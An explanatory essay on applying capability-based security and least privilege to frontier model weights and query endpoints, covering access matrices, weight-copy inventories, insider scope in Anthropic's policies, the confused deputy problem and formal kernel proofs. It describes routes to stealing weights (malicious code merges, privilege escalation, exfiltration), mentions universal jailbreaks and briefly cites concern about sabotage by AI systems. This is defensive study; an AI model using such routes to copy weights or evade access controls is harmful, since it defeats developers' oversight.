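# Capability-based security and least privilege for frontier model weights and inference access

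## What is protected, and what least privilege and capabilities mean

In capability-based security, a program can use a resource only if it holds a capability, which is an unforgeable reference that both names the resource and permits its use. Least privilege is the broader rule that each person and program gets only the access their current task needs, and only for as long as they need it. Operating systems researchers had worked out both ideas by the mid-1970s for computers that many people shared. The ideas now matter to companies that build frontier AI models (the most advanced of their time), because these companies have to stop unauthorized people from copying or querying their models.

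### Copies and queries

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output is useful, and a comparatively short program then uses them to turn an input into an output. Running the trained model is called inference. Someone with inference access, like nearly everyone who uses a commercial chatbot, can send prompts and receive answers but does not get a copy of the weights.

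The weights need the most protection because they hold the result of training. In its study of how to secure weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture and computing power to run it. The thief might infer the architecture, which is the layout of the model's calculations, from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process (about four tokens to three words). The developer's filters, usage logs and account bans are separate from the weights, so they do not apply to a stolen copy.

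Nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, warns that release is final and that users can get around the built-in safeguards by training the model further. Theft is just as final, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

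Query access is different because every prompt has to reach a machine the developer controls, and the developer can stop answering. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that all users would lose access, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of restricting use by nationality alone. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6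 Sol to customers the administration had approved. Both were then restricted models, meaning models that a developer offers only to chosen users or keeps for internal use.

If Anthropic's customers had held the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access to the model. But the cutoff was not very selective. A developer can withdraw access only as selectively as its records allow it to tell users apart. Users also keep the answers they have already received, and with enough of them can train another model, which is called distillation.

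### The access matrix

Suppose a researcher needs to run 500 test prompts on a restricted model to measure how often it gives dangerous advice. A serving program loads the weights and computes the answers, and an administrator manages the storage. All three are principals, a term for any person, program or AI agent that can receive access.

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, set out all the permissions in a system as a table, the access matrix. Each principal has a row (Lampson wrote of "domains"), each resource has a column, and each cell lists what that principal may do to that resource. For the researcher's project it might look like this:

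| | Weights file | Prompt service | Results folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | nothing | send 500 prompts | read, write |
| Serving program | read | operate | nothing |
| Storage administrator | change permissions | nothing | change permissions |

In a real system most cells are empty, so storing the whole table would be wasteful, and designers split it by column or by row. Splitting it by column gives each resource an access list. The list for the weights file contains only the serving program, which may read the file, and the administrator, who may change its permissions. Splitting it by row gives each user or program a set of references called capabilities. The researcher holds one that permits 500 prompts and another that opens the results folder. According to lecture slides from Stanford, most systems that students have used probably split the table by column, as Unix file permissions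 do.

At any one moment, access lists and capabilities record the same facts. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two are still not interchangeable, because the table is a snapshot and leaves out the rules by which its cells change. In the access-list systems they knew of, anyone who could change one entry for a resource could generally edit its whole list. In a capability system, each holder manages its own row.

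A developer who checks only the cells marked "read" will miss the administrator, who cannot read the weights but can change the permissions on them, and so could add "read" to the administrator's own cell and copy the file. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which gave the field much of its vocabulary, works through this problem with an imaginary user, O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever get at a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change the access rules, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. A principal's reach is everything it can obtain, either directly or by using its permissions to gain more.

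### Least privilege and its neighbours

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information. One of them, least privilege, requires every program and every user to operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reasons were that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. The researcher's job is to run 500 prompts, which doesn't require reading the weights. If "necessary" is read strictly, the principle also limits how long a permission should last, because the permission is no longer necessary once the job is done. Standing access, which stays in force when nobody is using it, is therefore hard to reconcile with the principle even when the original grant was sound.

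Two of the other principles matter nearly as much for AI models. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone may have changed the permission since. Under this principle, weights and queries differ in how often the developer can check. The developer can refuse any of 500 prompts, but can refuse a copy of the weights only once, before it is made, and has no control over how the copy is used afterward.

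Separation of privilege is the principle behind a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys. When different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what is inside. For model weights, the principle takes the form of two-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve any sensitive action. If changing the permissions on the weights file counts as sensitive, the administrator can use that shortcut only if a colleague colludes or approves the request without reading it.

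The remaining five principles are a simple design, no access by default, mechanisms that stay safe when outsiders know how they work, few mechanisms shared between users, and controls that people find easy to use. Saltzer and Schroeder drew all eight from experience rather than experiments, and offered them as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one may still be sound, but it needs closer review.

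### Five hundred prompts, two ways

The quickest way to get the researcher started is probably to assign a role, a named set of permissions, that includes reading the weights. The researcher can then log in, load the model onto a spare machine and run the tests. But the role grants far more access than the tests require, because reading the weights once is enough to copy them, and a copy can be run on any number of prompts on any subject.

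The excess spreads beyond the researcher, too. Every program that the researcher starts under the role can read the weights: the test script, the code libraries that the script loads, an AI coding agent that is fixing a bug in it. None of them has to name the permission it is using. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user", and they compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone it deems worthy. (Ambient authority also invites the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its own access on the outsider's behalf.)

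The alternative is to give the researcher a reference to a small program that only takes prompts and returns the model's answers. It stops after 500 answers or on Friday evening, whichever comes first. The program has no command for reading the weights, so neither the researcher, the script, nor anyone who steals the reference can use it to read them. These restrictions are not new. Lampson wanted protection systems to support a program that a customer "can only call, but not read", and gave the example of a compiler whose owner charges by the number of statements compiled. Saltzer and Schroeder mention passwords with an expiry date or a usage count.

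Suppose each answer can run to 2,000 tokens. A thief who took the reference before the first test could extract at most a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which is four or five megabytes of text. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and even that comparison understates how much more the role exposes, because a thief with the weights could keep generating text for under five dollars per million tokens at RAND's price.

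The developer made the researcher's reference by attenuating one that permits unlimited prompts. Attenuation means deriving from one permission another that allows less. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, describes an early form of the idea, in which some users receive a capability to read and write a stored segment and others a capability only to read it. The researcher can attenuate the reference again for a script that runs the 50 prompts about chemistry, by passing it a reference that permits only 50 prompts, which count against the same 500-prompt limit.

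Passing access on like this is called delegation, and its limits depend on the kind of system. In an object-capability system, programs consist of components that can act on one another only through references they hold, and every reference is a capability. The researcher's component can hand the 50-prompt reference to the script only because it already holds a reference to the script. Two components with no path of references between them cannot start sharing access. That guarantee needs an operating system or programming language that keeps references separate from ordinary data. Over a network, the reference is often a bearer credential, a secret string that works for anyone who holds it, so a person can pass on access by pasting the string anywhere.

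Revocation is the withdrawal of access after someone has granted it. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems* describes three difficulties with a simple capability system, using an example in which Doe grants Smith access to a segment. Once Smith has stored a copy of the capability somewhere unknown, Doe cannot disable it without destroying the segment. Smith can also give copies to others without Doe's knowledge. Doe can find out who currently has access only by searching the entire system.

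Miller and colleagues trace the remedy for the first difficulty to work by Redell in 1974. Doe gives Smith a reference to a forwarder, a go-between that passes requests along, instead of the real reference, and keeps the power to switch the forwarder off. In the researcher's case, the counting program is already a forwarder. If the developer switches it off after prompt 212, the researcher still has the reference, but it no longer works, and neither does the script's 50-prompt reference. Complete mediation matters here too, because if the service checks the reference only when a session opens, prompts 213 to 500 may still go through. The forwarder also removes much of the second difficulty, since switching it off disables every copy at once. It helps less with the third, because the developer can switch it off without learning who has been using it, whereas with an access list the developer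 could have read the column.

RAND's work suggests that much of a developer's work could run through a reference like this, because most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to all of them and can go through interfaces that resist copying. "Most" is a judgement rather than a count, from a study that relied heavily on interviews with 32 specialists. Someone who studies a model's internal workings needs more than prompts and answers. The serving program also still has to read the weights, so the narrow reference reduces the number of principals that can copy them, but not to zero. The counter tracks only the number of requests, so 500 requests for help with a weapon use it up as fast as 500 harmless ones.

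### Two other meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" means something else in POSIX, a family of standards for Unix-like systems. A POSIX capability is one of a fixed set of flags, each of which gives a running program some power over the whole machine. Miller and colleagues give the example of CAP_CHOWN, the power to change the ownership of any file on the system. Nobody can limit this flag to a particular file. On a machine that stores weights, a program with the flag could make itself the owner of the weights file, so an administrator who mistakes POSIX capabilities for capability-based security may give a program more access instead of limiting it.

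In AI research, however, a model's capabilities are the things it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word this way in its glossary, which defines "emergent capabilities" as those that arise unexpectedly during training. An instruction to "limit the model's capabilities" could therefore mean making the model worse at finding software flaws or taking away its access to a database. Using "abilities" for what a model can do reduces the risk of confusion.

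## Listing every route to the weights and to the model

Before narrowing anyone's access, a developer has to find out who has it. This means listing every copy of the weights and every place that accepts prompts for the model, then identifying the people and programs that could reach each one. The work is more tedious than difficult, and it can turn up many people who never asked for access to the weights and don't know they have it.

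### Copies and endpoints

A model in use exists in more copies than the one in the main store:

| Copy | Why it exists | People who are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) | Training can resume after a crash | Anyone who can start a training job |
| Converted versions | They run faster or take less memory | Engineers who run the conversion |
| Caches on serving machines | The model starts sooner | Administrators of those machines |
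| Backups | Recovery after a failure | Anyone who can restore one elsewhere |
| Memory of the accelerators (the chips that run the model) | The chips need the weights to compute answers | Anyone who can attach a debugger or save the memory to disk |
| Copies in partner clouds | Partners sell access to their own customers | The partner's staff |

The list should also include encrypted copies, everyone who can use their keys, and old versions of the model. A checkpoint from before the model learned to refuse dangerous requests may be worth more to a thief than the finished model. Frontier models occupy terabytes, which RAND expected to make unauthorized copying easier to notice. Forgotten copies should be easier to find for the same reason, although developers often split the weights across many smaller files.

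Prompts reach the model through endpoints, the addresses where a program accepts input for it. The public service and the chat app are the obvious ones, but staff may also query the model through test scripts, coding tools and debugging pages that people don't usually think of as products. Every endpoint needs a machine that holds the weights, so the developer can check the list of endpoints against the list of weight copies. If an endpoint has no matching copy, the list of copies is incomplete.

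Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) includes a public inventory of this kind. It lists the company's main models and the platforms that serve them, which are Anthropic's own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Separate rows cover a government version in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, models for internal use, and small models that screen for misuse. Anthropic noted that it does not monitor usage of the government version. Whether usage is monitored is worth recording for any endpoint, because a developer can't spot misuse in queries it never sees.

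But Anthropic built the table to assess how risky its models are, so it combined many minor models into single rows and did not count the people with access. It also left out its human-feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people used models without bioweapon filters through those platforms.

### Following the access outward

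For each copy of the weights, the developer asks who can read it now, who can give themselves permission to read it, and who can change code that runs with permission to read it.

Access lists and cloud roles show most of who can read a copy of the weights now. But people who aren't on a file's access list may still be able to give themselves access. One administrator can edit the file's permissions, another can add members to the group that reads it, and someone on the help desk can reset a reader's password and log in as that person.

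Code is the easiest route to overlook. The serving program has to read the weights, so anyone who can merge a change into it can add a few lines that copy them elsewhere. Anyone who controls a library the program loads, the system that builds it, or the settings of the machine it runs on can do the same.

If an engineer can change the serving program, anyone who can take over the engineer's account can change it too. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the same problem with an imaginary user, O'Hara, who might change the rules about who may change the rules. To find these indirect routes, the developer starts with the people and programs that can read the weights now, adds every person or program that could act through one of them without help, and repeats the search from the enlarged list until a complete pass adds nothing. The search must end because the number of people and programs is finite,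 and the final list contains all those that can reach the weights, directly or through others. Tools that compute cloud permissions can do part of this search.

If a step needs a second person's approval, the developer should list the two people as a pair, since neither can take that route alone. The list should also include programs, because an AI agent that can merge code into the serving system has the same reach as an engineer who can.

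The questions also apply to endpoints, where they concern who holds a credential, who can issue one, and who can change the program that checks credentials.

### From 12 people to 70

Suppose 12 people at a developer can read the weights, 8 can assign the role that permits reading, and 60 engineers can merge code into the serving system. Ten people belong to two groups each, so 70 people have a route to the weights, though a manager who asked how many have access would probably be told 12.

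Give each of them a 2% chance per year that an attacker takes over their account or laptop, and assume that these events are independent. One person then has a 98% chance of getting through the year safely. The chance that all *n* people do is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, which makes the chance of at least one compromise

1 − 0.98ⁿ

For 12 people, that is about 22%. For 70 people, it is about 76%.

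The 2% is invented, but a smaller figure leaves a similar gap. At 0.5%, the chances are 6% and 30%. The calculation is more useful for comparing remedies than for prediction. Removing names from the access list of the weights file is the remedy that sounds most like least privilege, but it helps least here. Halving the number of direct readers this way lowers the reach to 64 at best and the chance to 73%. If the developer instead requires a second engineer to approve every change to the serving system, no more than 20 people can act alone, and the chance is at most 33%.

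Anthropic's safeguard plans from October 2024 included mandatory review of production code among the controls on access to weights (Anthropic, 2026). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), which covers what the company had built by May 2025, describes extra reviews for "some changes" to the code repositories that hold weights and security systems. Anthropic also used its model Claude to help review routine changes. The inventory should include any model whose approval can ever replace a person's.

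The assumption of independence is harder to defend than the 2%. Colleagues use the same login system, the same kind of laptop and many of the same code libraries, so a single flaw can expose all of them. In the extreme case, the only danger is a flaw in the login system that attackers exploit in one year out of 50. Each person still has a 2% yearly chance of compromise, but the chance of at least one compromise falls from 76% to 2%, and any compromise gives the attacker all 70 accounts at once.

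So the formula can overstate how often something goes wrong and understate how bad it would be. This matters a great deal for two-party authorization. In the login example, requiring a second approval adds no protection, because the attacker controls both accounts. Yet the formula implies that it would cut the risk roughly tenfold. With 12 independent readers, the chance that an attacker compromises at least two of them in the same year is about 2%, roughly a tenth of the chance of compromising at least one.

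Attackers also don't choose their targets at random. They are likely to prefer the administrator who can grant the role, or someone who reuses passwords. Someone who can reach the weights might also steal them deliberately, a risk that has little to do with how secure their laptop is. An attacker who compromises an account still has to find the weights and get terabytes of data out, so the 76% is only the chance that an attacker gets into a position to try.

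### Choosing the attacker

A developer cannot close every route to every attacker, so it has to decide which attackers to plan for. RAND's 2024 study supplied much of the vocabulary for this decision. It lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to gain access to the weights.

RAND's researchers listed a vector if they found evidence of its use in a real attack on a digital system. They also included vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and some that several experts said attackers had used, though there was no public evidence. That last group matters for planning against intelligence agencies, but outsiders can't check the experts' claims.

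The study sorts attacks into five categories by the attacker's resources and skill, from lowest to highest: amateurs; professional hackers looking for easy targets; criminal syndicates and insiders; ordinary operations by leading state-level organisations; and top-priority operations by the most powerful states. Each category has a matching security level, so a system at level 3 should probably stop a criminal syndicate. Level 5 now has a draft standard. A developer can pick a category, see which vectors that kind of attacker could use, and look for them in its inventory.

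The estimates of what each kind of attacker could do are structured expert opinion. RAND averaged and rounded the experts' scores, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND also asked them to concentrate on the estimates they thought were wrong, which saved them time but makes their silence on the others hard to interpret. The attacker categories are thresholds on a continuum, so it isn't worth arguing over whether a particular gang belongs in the second or the third.

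RAND also left the misuse of legitimate query services outside its scope. A developer that plans only against the 38 vectors has not yet decided which attackers to defend its endpoints against. The most likely attacker there may be a customer, or someone with a customer's stolen key.

Anthropic used a much shorter list in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that it thought might help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The list has six vectors, in the order of an attack. The first four are ways in: employees' devices, suppliers of software and other components, physical intrusion or coercion of staff, and systems hosted in the cloud. The fifth is privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access gains more. The sixth is exfiltration, or getting the data out.

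Most thefts would combine several of these. An attacker might infect an engineer's laptop, use the engineer's account to merge a change into the serving program, and have the program send the weights to an outside server. The list is therefore useful for checking each row of the inventory, since a defence at any stage can stop the attack.

Anthropic decided which attackers to plan for by considering who would become more dangerous with the model as well as who could get in. It promised to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate espionage teams. It excluded from this promise state programs that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups of similar strength, because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do.

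That reasoning is sound as long as the thief keeps the weights to itself. A state that gains little from a stolen model could still leak it, sell it, or lose it to a group that would gain a lot, and the developer could not recall the copy from any of them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to promise that it will meet them regardless of what its competitors do.

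### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's 2025 protections also excluded some insiders. Anthropic promised to reduce "basic" insider risk with robust controls but put "sophisticated" insider risk out of scope. Despite their names, the categories depend on access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them, and every other insider is basic.

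In the invented example, the 12 direct readers are sophisticated insiders. An engineer who has never logged in to a serving machine but can merge code that runs on one is harder to classify. If "access" is read narrowly, that engineer is a basic insider, and the developer has promised robust controls against someone who can take the weights with a single code change. If it is read broadly, the promise doesn't cover the engineer or most of the other people who can reach the weights.

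Before May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It explained in its policy's changelog why it widened the exclusion. The weapons threat it had in mind required many people to have an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than from theft. It also thought the employees who could steal the model were too few to affect the risk much. For the risks from automated AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves.

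These reasons support giving jailbreaks priority, but they are weaker support for leaving insider theft out of scope. If one employee published the weights, everyone with enough computing power to run the model would have an unguarded copy. Whether the number of possible thieves is small also depends on how the company counts them. In the example, 12 people can read the weights directly, but 70 can reach them by some route.

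Criminal groups are in scope, and they commonly get in by taking over an employee's account. If that employee can request access to the weights, the company has to defend against much the same actions that it has excluded from scope when the employee takes them willingly. Anthropic's two-party control helps. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. A thief with one stolen password would not get far, although two colluding employees might.

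The sharpest dispute has been about employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run Anthropic's models in their own data centres. A critic argued publicly that an espionage team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, so the critic concluded that it was probably breaking its own policy. The critic thought such a theft unlikely, and objected mainly that Anthropic was not doing what it had promised.

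An Anthropic employee replied that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders covered this case. The critic answered that most readers would take "insider" to mean an Anthropic employee, and estimated that the broader meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people rather than the 50 to 100 readers would expect.

The employee then explained that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights. He doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had such access, and he did not know why the definition referred to access to "systems". His impression was that technicians with physical access but no authorization were in scope, and that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He said he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

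The disagreement is therefore about a technician who can open the server but has no permission to read what is on it. Anthropic's definition, taken literally, makes this person a sophisticated insider, so the company does not have to defend against them. On the employee's reading, the company must defend against the technician and believes it does.

That depends on the hardware. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot access customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have a long record of defeating such protections. Anthropic requires the companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders and approval of access for model deployments. But it has not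 published enough about how it checks these controls for an outsider to settle the question.

The employee said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2, but it does not include clearer wording. In that version, Anthropic no longer defines "insider", mentions the exclusion only in the changelog, and does not mention data-centre staff, though it does promise to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections.

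The February *Risk Report* kept sophisticated insiders out of scope and repeated the disputed phrase about access to systems. Anthropic published another *Risk Report* (2026) in August, so February's wording may not be its latest.

The policy also includes a stricter recommendation for the industry, which would apply once models can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers then make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use that access to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to bind all employees and contractors, including the chief executive.

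A developer can avoid much of this argument by leaving the word "insider" out of its inventory and giving each group its own row, with the number of people, what they could do alone, and whether the security plan covers them. Suppose the developer in the example rents machines from a company with 30 technicians. If each of them could extract the weights from a server alone, the reach is 100 people and, on the same assumptions, the yearly chance of at least one compromise is 87%. If the hardware keeps them out, the reach stays at 70.

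## Access lists or capabilities: what operating systems research shows

An attacker can sometimes use a program's access without taking over the program, by giving it the name of a file that the program can open and the attacker can't. A program tricked in this way is called a confused deputy. The standard example is almost 50 years old and involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run.

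### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a SYSX file called STAT. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX so that it could write to STAT no matter who ran it.

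SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing records. One customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. Because the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

The fault was hard to repair because every part of the system had followed its rules. The compiler could have refused to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused any name in SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when programmers wrote the code, and some people had a right to write there. Refusing only BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concluded that the debugging code had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler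 its extra permission. To notice the change, someone would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Tymshare eventually fixed the problem by letting the compiler state whose permission it was using. If it asked to open BILL on the customer's authority, the request would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and they needed permission for things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for whether a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

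### Passing the permission with the name

The customer supplied the name BILL, Tymshare supplied the permission to write, and the operating system combined the two. With capabilities, the customer can't supply a name without the permission. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the debugging output file, and the compiler uses its own capability to write statistics to STAT. A customer who has no capability for BILL can't pass one, so the compiler doesn't have to check any names.

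Anyone who uses a Unix command line has seen both designs. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two ways of copying a file:

`cp draft.txt final.txt`

`cat < draft.txt > final.txt`

In the first, the copying program receives two names and must open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. In the second, the command shell opens both files and passes the program two file descriptors, numbers that stand for open files. The program still runs with all the user's access but doesn't need it. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe the same fix for Hardy's compiler, in which a small launcher opens the debugging file and passes on the descriptor.

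The same fault could leak a model's weights. Suppose a developer runs a service that converts checkpoints into a faster format. Researchers send it the path of a checkpoint and the path of a folder for the result. The service can read every checkpoint, because any of them might need converting. If a researcher with no access to a restricted model sends the path of its weights and the path of a personal folder, the service writes a converted copy to that folder.

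Karp, a computer scientist, wrote on a web standards mailing list that many services identify the user, then use their own permission to read whatever the user names. A careful programmer would make the conversion service first check the researcher's permission for both paths. That is close to Tymshare's repair, and it protects only the places where a programmer remembered to add the check. If the researcher instead has to send one capability to read the checkpoint and another to write to the folder, the service needs no standing access to any checkpoint.

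A program can still use capabilities carelessly. If it collects them from several people and tries each one until something works, an attacker can confuse it again. Miller and colleagues therefore advise that a program keep track of what each capability is for.

Hardy's evidence is one incident with some details changed, and he worked for the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities. Neither fact weakens his argument much, because anyone can follow the steps and see that they work, but the argument doesn't show how often such attacks happen. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) supports part of it with a formal proof that access control and object-capability systems are fundamentally different.

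### From Dennis and Van Horn to CHERI

According to Shapiro's *Thinking About Capabilities* (2004), the term "capability" comes from a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn, who used it for an object's name paired with a set of access rights. Such a pair gives no protection if a program can write one for itself. Most designers have therefore kept capabilities in separate parts of memory that ordinary instructions can't change, while others have used hardware to tag each capability. By 1984, IBM and Intel had both designed commercial capability-based machines (Levy, *Capability Based Computer Systems*, 1984).

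In KeyKOS, programs used capabilities for everything, including ordinary files and directories. Its designers had worried that capabilities would fill most of the storage, but Hardy reports that their systems ran very well and were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He gives no measurements. He also warns that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. Adding capabilities to an existing cluster would create such a combination.

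EROS was a redesign of KeyKOS. *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* (Shapiro, 1996) reports that the EROS kernel, the core of the operating system, took up less than 64 kilobytes, including a mechanism for saving the state of the whole system. Lecture notes from UNSW (2002) describe one of EROS's more useful inventions, the weak capability. Any capability that a program reads through a weak one becomes weak and read-only itself. A program with a weak capability for a folder can therefore inspect everything in it, and everything those items lead to, but can't change any of it.

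A small kernel is easier to trust, and mathematicians can attempt to prove that it is secure. The developers of seL4, another capability-based kernel, have taken this furthest. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved limits on what each program can write and how permissions can change, and checked the proof by computer. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues then proved that the kernel controls the flow of information between programs. Their proof applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, while earlier proofs of this kind had not covered an implementation of a general-purpose kernel. The seL4 project now states its results for the binary code that runs on ARM and RISC-V processors, but not for binary code on the x86 processors in many data-centre servers.

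The proofs depend on assumptions, some of which matter a great deal for AI. According to 2013 slides from NICTA, the Australian research organisation where the team worked, the information-flow proof holds only if the kernel delivers no interrupts from devices and direct memory access is off. Direct memory access lets a device such as a graphics card read and write memory without going through the processor. The proof also does not cover timing channels, in which one program signals to another by changing how long something takes.

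According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, faults could also remain in the startup code, cache-handling code and handwritten assembly, which people have reviewed by hand. The security guarantee in the seL4 white paper applies "in a correctly configured" system. If an administrator gives the wrong program a capability for the weights, the kernel will let that program read them.

Closing timing channels may require new hardware. In tests described by Sison (2026), x86 and two ARM platforms had no instruction to clear many of the internal components where one program can leave traces for the next. Some of these components couldn't be switched off either, so no operating system could close the channel. Sison's group has been extending seL4's proofs to include the requirements for closing such channels.

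Capsicum was designed to let people use capabilities without giving up Unix. A program under Capsicum opens the files it needs and then enters a mode in which it can't open anything else by name. From then on it works through file descriptors, each of which can have its own limits. Capsicum's designers adapted Google's Chromium browser and several basic utilities in FreeBSD, a version of Unix, to use it. FreeBSD includes Capsicum, but a program benefits only if its programmers have worked out what it needs to open and when it can give up access to everything else.

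Neumann and Watson (2010) described a project that drew on EROS, seL4 and Capsicum to design secure hardware and software together. The project led to CHERI, in which the processor treats pointers (the references that programs use to find data in memory) as capabilities. Each pointer carries limits on which part of memory it can reach and what the program may do there. A program that tries to read past the end of its data stops with an error, whereas on an ordinary processor it might read the neighbouring data.

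CHERI would make it harder to take over the conversion service through a memory bug, but it wouldn't solve Hardy's problem, because the service could still convert the wrong checkpoint on request. CHERI also needs compatible processors and recompiled software, so a developer can't simply turn it on in an existing cluster.

The most widely used operating systems contain both designs. They check the user's account when a program opens a file, and they let programs pass file descriptors to each other. Miller and Shapiro found it ironic that people call only the first of these access control.

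### Can this person ever get access?

With either design, a developer will want to know whether a particular person could ever obtain permission to read the weights. If the set of people and programs is fixed, the developer can find out by repeating the search for indirect routes until it turns up nothing new. But many systems let users create new accounts, roles and services, so the search might never end.

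Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem, known as the safety question. Their model consists of an access matrix and a list of commands that change it. Each command checks that certain permissions are present and then performs steps such as adding a permission or creating a user. One command might check that Sam owns a file and then give Joe permission to read it. The matrix is unsafe for a permission if some sequence of commands could put that permission in a cell that didn't have it before.

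Under this definition, almost any system in which people can share files is unsafe, because an owner can always give others access to a file. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted people from the matrix before testing whether the system is safe. For the weights, the developer would remove the administrators it trusts and ask whether anyone else could obtain access without their help.

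They proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every possible set of commands. They did this by building a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, entirely out of permissions. Each user in the matrix represents one square of the tape, and each user owns the next, which puts the squares in order. A user's permissions over itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is reading that square, the machine's state.

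Each command carries out one move of the machine. It deletes the old symbol, adds the new one and passes the "state" permission to the next user in the chain, creating a new user if the tape has run out. A particular permission appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary Turing machine will do that, so none can predict whether the permission will appear.

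This result is easy to overstate. Miller and Shapiro point out that people often take it to mean that nobody can ever answer the safety question, when it means that it is "depressingly easy" to design a system for which nobody can. The answer depends on the rules for changing permissions:

| Rules | Can an algorithm always answer? |
|---|---|
| Any commands | No |
| Any commands, but none that create users or files | Yes, but it probably takes far too long on a large system |
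| Each command performs a single step | Yes, but few real systems are this simple |
| The take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, though its main result survives. One error came from ignoring commands that delete permissions. If Sam withdraws Joe's access to a file and then restores it, the original definition counts the restoration as a leak, because Joe didn't have access just before the second command. Tripunitara and Li think Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman probably meant to ask whether anyone could get a permission they didn't have at the start, which is also the more useful question for an audit.

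Researchers developed the take-grant model in response to the 1976 result. It represents a system as a graph, in which an arrow from one node to another shows what permissions the first has over the second. It has only four rules. If you have the "take" permission over a program, you can acquire any permission the program has. If you have "grant" over it, you can give it any permission you have. You can also create a new node and give yourself any permissions over it, and you can give up permissions you already have.

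Suppose an engineer can change what a build service runs, the build service supplies the code for the serving program, and the serving program can read the weights. Being able to change a program's code amounts to having "take" over it:

engineer → *take* → build service → *take* → serving program → *read* → weights

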